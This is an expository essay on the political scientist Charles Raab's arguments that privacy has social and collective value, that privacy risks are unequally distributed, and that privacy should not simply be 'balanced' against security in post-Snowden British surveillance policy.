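# Charles Raab on privacy as a social and collective value

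## Privacy as an individual right, and Regan's case for its social value (to 1995)

Charles Raab is a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh who works on privacy, surveillance and the regulation of personal data. Since the 1990s he has argued, often with Colin Bennett of the University of Victoria in Canada, that privacy matters to society and democratic politics as well as to the individual. Raab (2017) summarised this view in *Privacy, Security, Surveillance and Regulation*, a lecture for informatics students: "privacy protection is both an individual and a public interest". He accepts that privacy is an individual right, which he calls fundamental but not absolute, but objects to treating it only as an individual right.

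Raab took much of his starting point from the American political scientist Priscilla Regan. In *Legislating Privacy*, Regan (1995) asked why Congress had found it so hard to pass privacy laws, and answered that part of the reason was how most people then understood privacy.

### The individual against the organisation

That understanding involves a data subject, the person whom the personal data describe, and a data user, the organisation that collects or processes the data (called the "controller" in current European law). Privacy is then a right or claim that the data subject holds against the data user. In *The Distribution of Privacy Risks*, Raab and Bennett (1998) treat this view as the field's convention, and in later work they call it the conventional privacy paradigm.

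Privacy as an individual right has two classic statements. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a "right to be let alone" in the *Harvard Law Review*. In 1967 Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* defined privacy as a person's claim to decide when, how and how far information about them reaches other people. Westin's definition is better suited to a world of files, because a bank has to keep information about its customers, but they can still hope for some say in what it passes on. By 1986 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was using these definitions to introduce the subject in *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, part of a study on which Regan was the principal author.

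Policy took the idea of control from Westin, but he was less of an individualist than this suggests. His definition of privacy extended the claim to groups and institutions. In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, Westin (2003) drew on the 1967 book to discuss privacy in political and socio-cultural settings as well as personal ones.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare worked out an influential American version of control as rules that a records office could follow. In *Safeguards for Privacy*, a chapter of its report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the committee rejected the idea that individuals should decide alone what happens to their records, because most records serve both the individual and the organisation that keeps them. A patient, for example, wants the hospital to have a file. The committee instead proposed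 "mutuality", which would give individuals a right to take part in deciding what a record contains and who uses it. Keeping or using records without procedures for this would count as an unfair information practice unless a law specifically authorised it.

Guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and a Council of Europe convention spread similar rules, known as the fair information principles, to data protection laws around the world. In Raab and Bennett's paraphrase, an organisation must obtain data fairly and lawfully, use and disclose them only for lawful purposes, hold no more than is relevant, keep them accurate, up to date and secure, discard them when the purpose no longer applies, and let people see the data held about them.

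An organisation can obey all of these principles and still keep files on everybody. Suppose a transport authority logs every journey every passenger makes. The log is lawful because a statute authorises it. Its stated purpose is planning and fraud detection, and full journey histories are relevant to both. The authority encrypts the log, corrects mistakes, deletes entries after the ten years it has announced, and sends any passenger who asks a copy of their own records. The principles don't clearly prohibit such a log. The ban on excessive data sometimes limits collection, but "excessive" is relative to a purpose that the data user usually gets to describe.

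Raab and Bennett trace the gap to the procedural character of the principles, which govern how an organisation handles data but mostly leave open whether it should have the data at all. The 1973 committee conceded that its formula could not settle in advance "which data should or may be recorded and used, or why, and when". One can defend that as a division of labour in which legislatures decide what organisations may record and officials police the procedure. Regan's book is in effect a study of how well one legislature made those decisions.

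### What Regan found in Congress

Regan followed disputes over computer databases, over wiretapping and other interception of communications, and over employers' use of lie detectors. Congress passed laws on all three. The Privacy Act of 1974 applied fair information principles to federal agencies. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the wiretap rules to email and data transmission, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stopped most private employers from testing staff and applicants. But the laws passed years or decades after the issues first reached Congress, and they were weaker than their sponsors had wanted. In 1974, for instance, the Senate voted for a permanent privacy commission, but the Act provided only for a temporary one to study the subject.

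Her explanation starts from how the two sides argued. Supporters of a bill spoke of the individual's right to privacy. Hardly anyone in Congress was against privacy, but opponents could argue for competing public benefits instead. Federal agencies talked about efficient government, police about crime, and employers about theft by staff. The question became how much of these benefits the country should give up so that some individuals could keep information to themselves, and privacy usually lost ground when the debate was framed this way. In 2018, in a short retrospective essay also called *Legislating Privacy*, Regan repeated that the individualistic conception had been an unfruitful basis for policy. She expected a social conception to change both the language of the debate and how interests lined up.

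The legal scholar Daniel Solove makes a parallel argument in *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right* (2011). He warns that individual rights would rarely outweigh social interests if their value were purely individual. He follows the philosopher John Dewey in justifying civil liberties by their value to society, arguing that a society refrains from intruding on its members because it is a better place to live when they have some space.

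The record in Congress only partly supports Regan's diagnosis. Well-organised opponents can beat a diffuse public on almost any issue, and a bill defended for its value to society instead of the individual might have lost too. The polygraph law, the closest of the three to an outright ban, had the support of organised labour, which suggests that allies mattered a good deal. With three cases from one legislature, all argued in much the same terms, it is hard to separate the effect of a weak idea from that of strong opposition.

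### Common, public and collective value

Regan's remedy was to add to the individual right an account of why privacy matters to everyone. She gave three grounds.

Regan argues that privacy is a common value because all people want some of it and broadly agree that it is important, even if they differ on what should be private, such as a salary or a diagnosis. Similarly, people of different faiths, and of none, share an interest in religious freedom though they use it differently. Regan (1999) cited opinion polls as evidence in *Privacy as a Common Good in the Digital World*, a conference paper that applied the book's scheme to the internet. In a 1997 Harris survey, more than half of the people not yet online said they would be more likely to go online if their personal information and communications were protected. The claim that privacy is a common value is the weakest of her three, because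 agreement that some privacy matters gives a legislator little help with a particular database, and everyone can want privacy mainly for themselves.

Regan calls privacy's usefulness to democracy its public value. She argues that people who think they are being monitored, even for administrative purposes, say less about politics, which makes public debate poorer for everyone, including those with nothing to hide. They are also less likely to join a group whose membership the authorities would like to know. Privacy also limits what the state may do. In her 2018 essay, she credits Carl Friedrich, who in 1971 had already distinguished the political interest in privacy from the "individualistic and libertarian" one. The argument is strong where it applies, but it justifies privacy only as far as privacy serves democracy, which also needs disclosure. The 1973 committee had noted how easily privacy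 conflicts with a free press and the public's right to know.

Collective value is the most original of the three and the hardest to define. Raab, summarising Regan, describes privacy in economists' terms as a good that nobody can divide among individuals or keep others from enjoying, and that markets supply inefficiently. Regan herself wrote in 1999 that technology and market forces were making it hard for any one person to have privacy unless everyone had a similar minimum level of it. Her wording describes a dependence between people rather than a type of good, and that dependence can exist even where some kinds of privacy are for sale.

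A hypothetical example shows how this dependence works. A delivery firm with three drivers learns from its health insurer's anonymised summary that exactly one of them takes medication for depression. Knowing nothing else, the firm can put the chance at only one in three for each driver. Ana, who doesn't take the medication, shows the manager her medical record to clear herself, which raises the chance for Ben and Carl to one in two. Ben then clears himself in the same way, for the same good reason. The firm now knows for certain that Carl takes the medication, although he has told it nothing.

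Carl used the control that the conventional paradigm offers him. He withheld his record, but it made no difference, because the firm got the missing information through other people's choices. Ana and Ben also consented, and each gained by it. A rule against the firm's accepting medical records from any of the three would have protected Carl, but it would also have stopped Ana from clearing herself. The polygraph law works in roughly this way, forbidding most private employers even to suggest a test, however willing the worker is. In a large population, a firm doesn't need the insurer's summary. If it knows enough about the people who disclose, it can make estimates about similar people who don't.

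### How far privacy is a public good

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can practicably be excluded from it. Street lighting is a standard example. The rule protecting the three drivers meets both conditions, and so does privacy built into a network, for the people who use it. Regan looked for the collective good in the internet's architecture, which in 1999 captured data about individual transactions by default without notifying anyone. Changing that default would benefit every user at once. Raab likewise says that privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a system from the start, supplies a collective good to all users rather than an optional extra for those who care about privacy.

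But much privacy fails this test because people can get it individually, with an unlisted telephone number, an encrypted message or a cash purchase. In Regan's example of a shopping mall, a shopper who wears a disguise and pays cash gains privacy without reducing the next shopper's. Each shopper's privacy starts to depend on the others' behaviour when the management, after trouble with people who hid their identity, installs cameras and everybody loses privacy. This is presumably why Regan wrote that privacy was "becoming" a collective value. Her claim is true of only some technologies and institutions.

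She also tried the related concept of a common-pool resource, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom had applied to fisheries and irrigation systems. Many users draw on such a resource, it is hard to exclude them, and overuse ruins it. Personal information is a little like that, since many organisations draw on the same flow and stale or false data spoil it for all of them. Regan concedes that the analogy fails for individual units, because a fish caught by one boat is gone, while any number of firms can use the same record of a purchase. The analogy is also awkward because the organisations that use the data have reason to conserve good data, which is different from protecting anyone's privacy.

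Her argument about markets is stronger, and it does not need privacy to be a pure public good. Someone buying a book online is thinking about the book, and the privacy choice that comes with the purchase takes extra effort. Even the *New York Times* website, whose privacy notice had a good reputation, showed new users boxes for promotional email that were already ticked. Organisations, meanwhile, treat data as a resource, and a firm that collects less bears a cost that its competitors avoid. Regan concludes that the outcome is less privacy than social norms and people's stated preferences call for. A sceptic will reply that it is easy to say one wants privacy. Most people who could have had an unlisted number never took one, and internet use kept growing without the protections that the Harris respondents wanted. Regan answers that such choices have their own drawbacks (an unlisted number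 also keeps out old friends). She may well be right, but the behaviour is consistent with either explanation.

The legal economist Richard Posner had gone further in 1978, arguing that privacy is socially costly. In his view, people want control over information so that they can hide discreditable facts, and those who deal with them have a legitimate interest in finding out. A right to privacy then amounts to a right to misrepresent oneself at everyone else's expense. Regan replies that too little privacy has similar costs, because people stay offline or lie about their age and income on web forms, which spoils the data. This does not show that the costs Posner identified are small. Those costs also arise in the example of the three drivers, where a rule that shields Carl leaves Ana under a suspicion she could have removed.

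Twenty years after Regan's book, the legal scholars Fairfield and Engel (2015) argued in *Privacy as a Public Good* that privacy has aspects of a public good. They pointed to experiments in which groups cooperate much more than neoclassical economics predicts. Communication, framing and sanctions can help groups cooperate, and they infer that communities can manage such goods without heavy-handed government. In *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, Regan (2016) objected to how they depicted individuals in groups and asked for a clearer concept of a group. She also wanted more analysis of the platforms on which groups meet, and asked what government intervention privacy might need. The platforms look like the most serious difficulty, because members of a social network would have to organise on a system whose owner profits from what they disclose, whereas the designer of a laboratory game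 has no stake in the result.

Regan's later work focuses more on politics and law. Her chapter *Privacy and the common good* (2015) returns to privacy's role in a democratic state, where it helps people exercise their civil rights, constrains government, and keeps the political public from fragmenting. In *The Fertile Dark Matter of Privacy takes on the Dark Patterns*, Mulligan, Regan and King (2020) call for regulation to protect privacy's collective and public value by changing the corporate, social and political conditions in which people make privacy choices.

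## Who gets what data protection? Unequal privacy risks (1995–2006)

Regan argues in *Legislating Privacy* that everyone has a stake in privacy, but she leaves open whether everyone gets a similar amount of it. Raab raised this question in a 1995 book chapter whose title ended with "Who gets what data protection?", an echo of the political scientist Harold Lasswell's definition of politics as who gets what, when and how. Raab and Bennett returned to it in *Distributing Privacy*, a paper for a 1996 computer ethics conference, and asked how far data protection could "promote equality in the distribution of privacy". They treated the question most fully in their 1998 article, *The Distribution of Privacy Risks*.

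The question covers both how exposed people are to harm from the use of their data and how well the rules protect them, which can vary independently. For example, a hospital patient's file is very revealing, but the doctors who hold it have strict duties of confidence, while a mailing-list entry reveals little and hardly anybody guards it. Raab and Bennett wrote that regulators, data users and the public all lacked the information to say how either exposure or protection varied between groups such as women and men or rich and poor.

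### One data subject for everybody

The fair information principles give every data subject the same rights. Raab and Bennett don't propose giving anyone fewer rights, but they object that the principles take no account of how people's circumstances differ. One of their examples is the enforced access request, in which an employer, for instance, tells a job applicant to obtain their own criminal or medical record and hand it over. The employer is then using a right meant for checking on organisations to check on the applicant. An applicant with a clean record, or with several other job offers, loses little.

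Part of the trouble is that a data protection agency deals regularly with banks, direct marketers, credit reference agencies and the police, and learns how they work, but knows the people in their files mostly as "the public". Raab and Bennett compare this to medieval maps, which were fairly accurate for Europe and poor for the lands overseas. They found a few exceptions, such as Australian surveys of the privacy concerns of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in the Northern Territory. Knowing so little about the people does most damage when a regulator has to weigh someone's privacy against an organisation's interests, because the organisation can often put a figure on what a restriction would cost it.

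Lawmakers had recognized that some data processing is riskier, but they classified it by type of data. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive set special rules for data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health and sex life. Many laws also relaxed the rules for supposedly harmless records such as payrolls. Raab and Bennett wanted regulators to concentrate on "persons at risk, not risky data as such". For example, a home address is not on the directive's list, and most people give theirs out without much worry, but disclosing it can put a woman who has left a violent partner in serious danger.

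They acknowledge that the list indirectly helps some vulnerable groups. They say less about its practical advantage, which is that a company can tell in advance whether a database contains health records, but might have to ask its customers more questions to find out which of them are at risk.

It is also unclear whether a regulator should pursue equality. Raab and Bennett concede that one could leave equity to elected politicians, and that governments may tell data protection officials to stick to procedure and not become "activists". One solution is to change the law that the officials apply. Tzanou (2020), in *The Future of EU Data Privacy Law*, argues that European data protection law has missed basic questions about the privacy of women and poor people, and that lawmakers should rebuild it to pursue substantive equality, meaning equality in people's actual situations as well as in their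 formal rights. She still had to make this case more than twenty years after the 1998 article, which suggests that the article had little effect on legislation.

### Following groups across sectors

Raab and Bennett propose replacing the abstract data subject in two steps. Regulators would first look at the roles people have in each sector, such as bank customer, benefits claimant, patient, suspect or taxpayer. A claimant and a bank customer face different demands for information and have different reasons to worry, so these roles are more useful than a single category called "the public". But the same person has many of these roles at once. They imagine a woman who tells her doctor things she would not tell her bank, and who doesn't want the benefits office talking to her landlord. The second step is therefore to follow social groups, defined by age, sex, income, education or health, through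 all the sectors they deal with.

The result would resemble a grid with groups down the side and sectors along the top. For each cell, a researcher would ask how much information the organisations demand, what could go wrong with it, and what protection people have in practice. A footnote suggests adding time to see whether a group's position is getting better or worse.

Raab and Bennett wanted the grid filled in with evidence because they distrusted the obvious guess that poor people have less privacy. Poor people do deal more with welfare agencies, which ask many personal questions. But in the 1990s it was better-off people who used credit cards and whom direct marketers targeted most precisely, and internet users were disproportionately young, educated, middle-class men. Raab and Bennett also call it "guesswork", however plausible, to conclude that the state watches the poor and business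 watches the middle class.

Their caution was reasonable given how little anyone had measured, but it applies mainly to how much information organisations collect. A marketer that misjudges a wealthy customer sends the wrong catalogue, while a benefits office that misjudges a claimant may stop the money for the rent. Poor people could easily have at least as much privacy as wealthy people, measured by the amount of data held on them, and still face a much larger risk.

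### What the surveys found

The evidence available in 1998 consisted mostly of opinion surveys. In 1994 the UK Data Protection Registrar, then the country's privacy regulator, published a survey of 1,000 people. Of these, 66% said that protecting personal privacy was "very important", and 72% were very or quite concerned about how much information organisations kept on them. They trusted doctors and the National Health Service most with their data (88%) and mail-order companies least (22%). Only 47% had heard of the Data Protection Act, even with prompting, ten years after Parliament passed it. Consistent with the complaint about what regulators knew, the Registrar published no breakdown by age, income or any other social characteristic, so the figures can't show which groups were worried or which knew their rights.

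American surveys were more detailed. The credit reference company Equifax commissioned a series from the pollster Harris, and the academic Alan Westin interpreted the results. In the 1994 survey of about 1,000 people, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about threats to privacy. Among Black respondents, 71% were "very" concerned, compared with 48% of white respondents. Concern was also much higher among people earning under $15,000 a year than among those earning over $75,000, and among people who had not finished high school than among college graduates. Some of the most worried groups, including Black respondents and the least educated, were also the most willing to accept a use of their data that they had opposed if it came with legal safeguards and remedies. Raab and Bennett found this especially interesting because it means that how concerned people are depends partly on the protection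 they expect.

An earlier Harris–Equifax survey, on medical information in 1993, is the best support for looking at groups and sectors together, because it found a pattern that questions about privacy in general would not have revealed. High earners and highly educated people were usually among the less concerned, but on many of the medical questions they were about as concerned as people with the least money and schooling. Westin pointed out that they were heavy users of mental health services and reported improper disclosures of their medical information much more often than the public did.

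In Canada, Ekos Research Associates reported in 1993 that older people, women, French speakers and the less educated were more afraid of serious invasions of privacy. It described a "class cleavage" and explained it by powerlessness. People with little money or influence had lost faith in government and other institutions, were less able to recognise a privacy problem or act on it, and could not afford the technology that might protect them. Yet this more fearful group was less exposed to telemarketing, most of which went to better-off Canadians. The report said marketers bothered them less because they had little to spend.

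By contrast, a 1991 Hungarian study found that people over 66 demanded less privacy than younger people did. The researchers thought this was because the elderly relied more on medical and social services and on other people's help, and so had to disclose more about their lives. Less educated Hungarians were also less sensitive about their information, the reverse of the North American pattern.

### Fear and exposure

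Raab and Bennett concede that none of this shows who is at risk. The surveys measured how worried people were, and the Canadian and Hungarian results suggest that worry can be high where exposure is low, or the reverse. The gap between Black and white Americans might reflect differences in how organisations treated their data, a general distrust of institutions (which was associated with concern about privacy throughout the 1994 survey), or both. The Equifax–Harris surveys also included a question on whether respondents had been victims of a privacy invasion, which is closer to measuring exposure, but people can only report the invasions they notice.

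Their answer comes from research on how people judge risks such as pollution. They cite the sociologist W. I. Thomas's 1928 observation that situations people define as real are real in their consequences. Patients who think a clinic leaks information may keep quiet about their symptoms whether or not it does, so a regulator has reason to take their fear seriously. They also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic and a 1992 Royal Society report to argue that expert estimates of risk depend on judgement too. Counting privacy harms requires first deciding what is a harm, such as whether a company harms a customer by labelling them unprofitable, and measurement can't settle that. Raab and Bennett had already said in the 1996 paper that they were not optimistic about a "scientific" measure of privacy risk independent of what people perceive.

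This is a good answer to someone who would ignore the surveys until experts have measured the "real" risk. It doesn't show that surveys of people's fears are evidence of their exposure to risk, and Raab and Bennett don't claim that it does. They still want researchers to estimate how likely and how serious the harms are for different groups, because "some science may be better than no science".

A made-up example shows what such research could find. Suppose a computer system checks 10,000 people for fraud. None of them has committed any, but the system flags 200 of them anyway, an error rate of 2%. Of the 10,000, 1,000 are benefit claimants. The 200 errors might fall on people in either of these ways:

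| | Number of people | Errors if spread evenly | Errors if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimants | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 50 (about 0.6%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

An auditor who looks only at the total number of errors cannot tell the two cases apart. But when the errors are concentrated among claimants, an innocent claimant is 27 times as likely as anyone else to come under suspicion. If the operator removes all 50 errors among the other 9,000 people, it can truthfully report a quarter fewer mistakes, while the rate for claimants stays at 15%. An opinion survey might not reveal this, since many of the 150 wrongly flagged claimants would not know that a computer had flagged them or that it flagged other people less often.

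The operator could work out the two rates from its own files, because it presumably knows who claims benefits. Finding out whether the errors fall more on one ethnic group is harder, because the operator would need to know people's ethnicity, which is among the data that the 1995 directive restricted most. Rules about risky data can therefore make it harder to identify the people at risk. Equal rates would not necessarily mean equal harm, because a false flag that delays a benefit payment does more damage than one that leads to an irritating letter.

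### Privacy for those who can pay

In *The Governance of Privacy* (2003, revised 2006), Bennett and Raab included the question of equality in a wider study of how governments and companies protect personal data. The book compares laws, industry self-regulation and privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption, which limit what others can learn. It also considers whether countries competing for investment will weaken their privacy rules or gradually converge on stronger ones.

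Somebody has to pay for privacy technologies, so access to them may be unequal. Bennett and Raab warn that if some people can buy protection more easily than others, the result will be "the information society's equivalent of 'gated communities'". The alternative is to build privacy into systems for everyone, in line with what Regan called its collective value. Raab quoted the passage in his 2017 lecture, where he called equality a "neglected dimension" of debates about privacy and security.

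Residents of gated communities who pay for their own guards have less reason to vote for a better police force. Similarly, customers who can buy their way out of tracking have less reason to complain about it, and those who can't would then lose the allies best able to get the rules changed. But paid protection doesn't always stay exclusive. By 2016 WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, for all its users at no charge. Making encryption the default, the kind of solution Bennett and Raab favoured, brought it to people who would never have bought it.

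### The objection from surveillance scholars

While Bennett and Raab were trying to widen the idea of privacy, some surveillance scholars wanted to stop relying on it. Stalder (2002), in *Privacy is not the antidote to surveillance*, describes privacy as a bubble around each person, who is supposed to control what enters and leaves. He thinks such control is unworkable when so much of ordinary life produces data. Nobody has time to make dozens of careful decisions about disclosure every day, and sometimes people want others to have their data, for example when they arrive unconscious at an emergency room. He would rather make data holders accountable, because he regards surveillance as "a structural problem of political power".

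Bennett and Raab reply that privacy is less solitary than such critics assume. They draw on Westin, who counted intimacy and anonymity among the states of privacy. Intimacy requires other people, and anonymity lets people move among strangers. Both help people take part in politics, by joining an association or voting without fear of being watched. So even the conventional privacy paradigm can recognize privacy's social value. This answers the charge that privacy means withdrawal from society, but not Stalder's practical point about the number of decisions, which counts against any scheme that relies on individual consent.

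The two sides disagree less about accountability than they seem to. Data protection laws already let people see their files and often provide a regulator to hear complaints. Stalder's example also shows why the distribution of risk matters. A bank customer who waits 25 minutes on the telephone can't tell whether the lines are busy or the bank has put her at the back of the queue because she is unprofitable. She might not find the answer in her own file. Somebody would have to compare waiting times across groups of customers, which is the sort of study Raab and Bennett had asked for.

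The dispute continued after the book. Bennett (2011), in *In Defense of Privacy*, accepted that the critics had opened up a broader field of research, but argued that they often relied on faulty assumptions about how people now framed the issue and how governments handled it. Bennett concluded that privacy had proved resilient as a concept and as a basis for activism, and that surveillance scholars "must learn to live with it". The disagreement was much smaller than Stalder's title suggests, since Gilliom (2011), in *A Response to Bennett's 'In Defence of Privacy'*, said that he wanted to do away only with "the regime of privacy" and would keep privacy itself as one part of the politics of surveillance.

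### Distribution and structure

Another criticism concerns the language of distribution itself. Johnson (2016), in *The Value—and Limits—of Distributive Justice in Information Privacy*, does not discuss Raab, but his argument bears directly on the question of who gets what. He takes this argument from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that theorists of fair distribution tend to take for granted the institutions that produce the shares. In one of her examples, residents who oppose a hazardous waste plant may object less to their share of the pollution than to having had no say in the decision. Young also thought it a mistake to treat rights and power as things people possess, because they are relations between people.

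Johnson applies this to the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. In a well-known story, a father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after the company sent her advertisements for baby goods. Johnson argues that Target's having the information was only part of the wrong. Target, rather than the daughter, also determined how her family would find out, and it could do so because large retailers set the terms on which people shop. They would still have that power if information were distributed more fairly.

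The same criticism applies to the fraud system. Even if its operator cut the error rate for claimants from 15% to 2%, claimants would still have no say in what counts as suspicious behaviour or whether the checks should happen at all. Johnson adds that standards for recording data can be biased in a way that nobody can challenge as a mistake, because the standards look objective and the clerk has applied them correctly.

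Raab and Bennett address some of these concerns. They want risk to be distributed more fairly, and a person's risk depends on relations with organisations, as the enforced access request shows. They mention "structured inegalitarian effects" of data processing, report the Canadian explanation based on powerlessness, and observe that data users are usually better organised politically than the public. They also hoped that evidence about vulnerable groups would help campaigners act on those groups' behalf, which partly responds to Young's concern with having a say. They go further in the warning about gated communities, where they identify the sale of protection on a market as a cause of inequality and propose to change it.

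They have much less to say about why welfare offices demand so much more than banks do, or who should decide what either may ask. The grid of groups and sectors is based on those institutions as they are. It can still help someone who wants to change them, because a rate of 15% against 0.6% is a good reason to ask how the system came to work that way, and Johnson says that questions of distribution need answers. But equality can't be the whole standard. A system that wrongly flagged 15% of everybody would distribute its errors evenly, and objecting to it requires a separate argument about how much surveillance is justified.

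## Privacy against security: Raab's case against "balancing" (1999–2017)

The question of how much surveillance is justified became urgent in British politics in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large cache of secret files. The files led to allegations that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were monitoring the whole internet. That December the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, called for evidence on whether the law on intercepting private communications was still adequate. It also asked what balance the country should strike between "the individual right to privacy and the collective right to security".

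In his written evidence to the Committee, *Privacy and Security Inquiry*, Raab (2014) called this question "mistaken, rhetorical and imprecise". He had doubted balancing since at least his 1999 essay on data protection, *From Balancing to Steering*, which he cited there alongside work by the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Jeremy Waldron.

### What was wrong with the question

The Committee described security as a collective good and privacy as an individual one. Raab argued, much as Regan had about Congress, that this framing puts privacy at a disadvantage, especially when people fear terrorism. But protecting one person's privacy also protects personal relationships and democratic politics. *Privacy, Social Values and the Public Interest* (Raab, 2012) had already reviewed the literature on this wider value, and Raab's evidence cited Regan's book among other sources. He concluded that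 individual privacy and collective security are "two expressions of a public interest".

At a hearing that October, recorded in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2014), Jim Killock, who ran the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, gave the example of police who had used their surveillance powers to see who journalists were in contact with. If sources stop talking to reporters as a result, everyone who would have read the story loses too.

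"Security" is ambiguous too. Raab pointed out that collective security could mean the security of a country, a neighbourhood or a social group, among other things, and could refer either to the actual probability of harm or to how safe people feel. These kinds of security can conflict. Killock told the Intelligence and Security Committee that when GCHQ breaks into a suspect's computer through a flaw in common software, it relies on that flaw staying unfixed, which leaves everybody else's computers open to criminals. In this case, pursuing national security weakens both the security and the privacy of ordinary users.

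Raab explored this overlap in a chapter called *Privacy as a Security Value* (2014). As he later summarised the argument for students, privacy is a protective and precautionary value that gives people a refuge from intrusion. Like security officials, its advocates are often driven by fear and want to prevent harm before it happens. In December 2013, the experts whom President Obama appointed to review American surveillance after Snowden had similarly described national security and personal privacy as "two different forms of security", citing the Fourth Amendment right of Americans to be secure in their homes and papers. This is a useful correction, but Raab acknowledged that it doesn't remove the conflict. For example, encryption that protects a phone from thieves also stops a detective with a warrant from reading it.

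The metaphor of a balance suggests that someone can weigh privacy and security in the same units. Raab doubted that anyone could know, or get others to agree on, "how much (and whose) privacy" should outweigh how much of whose security. People who recommend balancing rarely explain how to do it, who should decide, or how anyone could challenge the result. They often leave it unclear whether "balance" means the procedure or its outcome.

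British law gave weaker protection to communications with at least one end abroad, so people with relatives overseas were more likely to have theirs intercepted. A footnote in the inquiry's report, the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security* (2015), mentions the concern that this indirectly discriminated against ethnic minorities. The tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies had ruled in December 2014 that any such discrimination was sufficiently justified. Raab had written about this kind of unequal distribution of risk in the 1990s, and weighing "privacy" against "security" as single quantities hides it.

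Raab suggested that the Committee ask instead how to stop security from automatically taking priority over the other rights and values a measure affects. Overseers would find out what an operation was for and whether it worked, then make the agency show why it was necessary, proportionate and lawful. He also recommended two ideas from Obama's review group: a senior privacy official at the centre of security policy and a stronger oversight board with its own technology assessors.

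His question shifts the burden of proof onto the agencies but does not determine how much surveillance to allow, so an overseer could ask everything on Raab's list and still approve a very intrusive programme.

### What Raab accepted

Raab gave oral evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee on 15 October 2014, alongside Killock, two senior police officers and Peter Sommer, an expert witness on digital evidence. Julian Lewis, a member of the Committee, asked whether the agencies could intrude on someone's privacy with proper authority and specific evidence that the person was a threat. Raab said he "would not disagree with that", subject to necessity and proportionality. He wanted each measure assessed separately, so that an agency that could manage with two kinds of intrusion would not use three. He was more hesitant about surveillance that also covered a suspect's family and contacts.

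The harder problem was how to find plotters whom nobody yet suspected. The agencies said they needed to collect communications in bulk and search them. Raab replied that this depended on how much "bulk" meant. He understood that agencies could collect more than one person's data without taking everything, or work outwards from a narrower starting point, and he thought the Committee should investigate these methods with technical help. This was a reasonable request from someone who said he was no technologist, but it left open whether bulk collection could be acceptable if the alternatives didn't work.

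He also thought that the people overseeing the agencies, and Parliament generally, understood too little about technology. He recalled that when he first came to Britain fifty years earlier, nobody officially acknowledged that the agencies existed. Each step towards openness since then had brought warnings of "the end of civilisation as we know it".

### Do people trade privacy for security?

At the same hearing Raab said that people asked about particular situations, such as CCTV or body searches at airports, do not trade privacy off against security but "want both". He was drawing on PRISMS, an EU-funded research project he took part in. The project aimed to find out whether people judge new security technologies in terms of a trade-off, according to its entry on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In *Privacy and security*, a chapter from the project, Van den Broek, Ooms and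 colleagues describe the usual version of that idea as the belief that more security means less privacy and nobody can have both.

The project surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 EU countries. According to its final summary on CORDIS, the survey covered what people knew about privacy and security, how they perceived each in general, and what they thought of several specific security practices. Friedewald, Van Lieshout and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy and Security Perceptions of European Citizens*, found that both were important to people and that there was no significant correlation between how much they valued one and how much they valued the other. If people saw the two as a trade-off, one would expect those who valued security most to value privacy less.

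The project concluded that the trade-off approach was too simple to guide policy. The lack of correlation between valuing privacy and valuing security can't establish that, because someone who values both can still face a measure that gives more of one and less of the other. Similarly, families who value holidays may be no more or less likely than others to value a sound roof, but any of them may have to choose between the two when money is short.

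A British survey from January 2014 that made people choose between privacy and security produced a very different result. 71% of adults wanted the government to prioritise reducing the threat from terrorists and serious criminals even if this eroded people's right to privacy. Sir David Omand, a former head of the Home Office's civil service, cited the survey in *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*, submitted on the same day as Raab's evidence, and concluded that the public approved of the current "balance". Sommer warned the Committee that such results depend on the precise wording and on whether the latest news is about a terrorist attack or police abuse.

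Omand's question assumes the trade-off that PRISMS was trying to test, so the 71% isn't evidence that people normally think that way. It does suggest what many would choose if they had to. Raab's more basic objection to polls was that the validity of a right should not depend on public opinion, even that of a majority. That is a good reason not to rely much on either Omand's poll or PRISMS.

### The reports of 2015

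The Intelligence and Security Committee reported in March 2015 and kept the framing that Raab had criticised. It found that GCHQ's bulk interception operated on a very small percentage of the links that make up the internet, and that analysts read only a tiny fraction of what GCHQ collected. It wanted bulk interception to continue under tighter safeguards, and recommended a single new Act of Parliament to replace the piecemeal laws governing the agencies.

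Four privacy campaign groups objected to bulk collection in principle, and the Committee recorded their argument that it had a "chilling effect" on "society as a whole". Members then asked three of the campaigners whether they would still object if bulk interception had prevented terrorist attacks, and all three said yes. The Committee rejected the idea of letting some attacks happen "in order to uphold the individual right to privacy". This framing compares the deaths of many people with the preferences of one person and leaves out the effect on society, though the campaigners might well have lost the argument anyway.

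In *Security, Privacy and Oversight* (2017), Raab complained that the Committee had "never considered" that privacy might have value beyond the individual. This is slightly unfair, since the Committee had recorded the argument. He found the same contrast in a speech that month by Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, who spoke of "individuals who seek privacy" and "citizens who demand protection", and of "the privacy we desire and the security we need". Raab observed that the effect would be quite different if the words were reversed, so that people needed privacy as citizens and desired security as individuals.

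Two other reports that year were closer to his view. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, published *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, which criticised the "common and repeated assumption" that national security and personal privacy are opposed. The passage repeats Raab's evidence almost word for word. RUSI also agreed there was no metric for weighing rights, and called privacy a prerequisite for democracy, partly because journalists and lawyers who challenge the state must be confident that nobody is spying on them. But it thought one could set firm standards for adjusting rights to each other without a metric.

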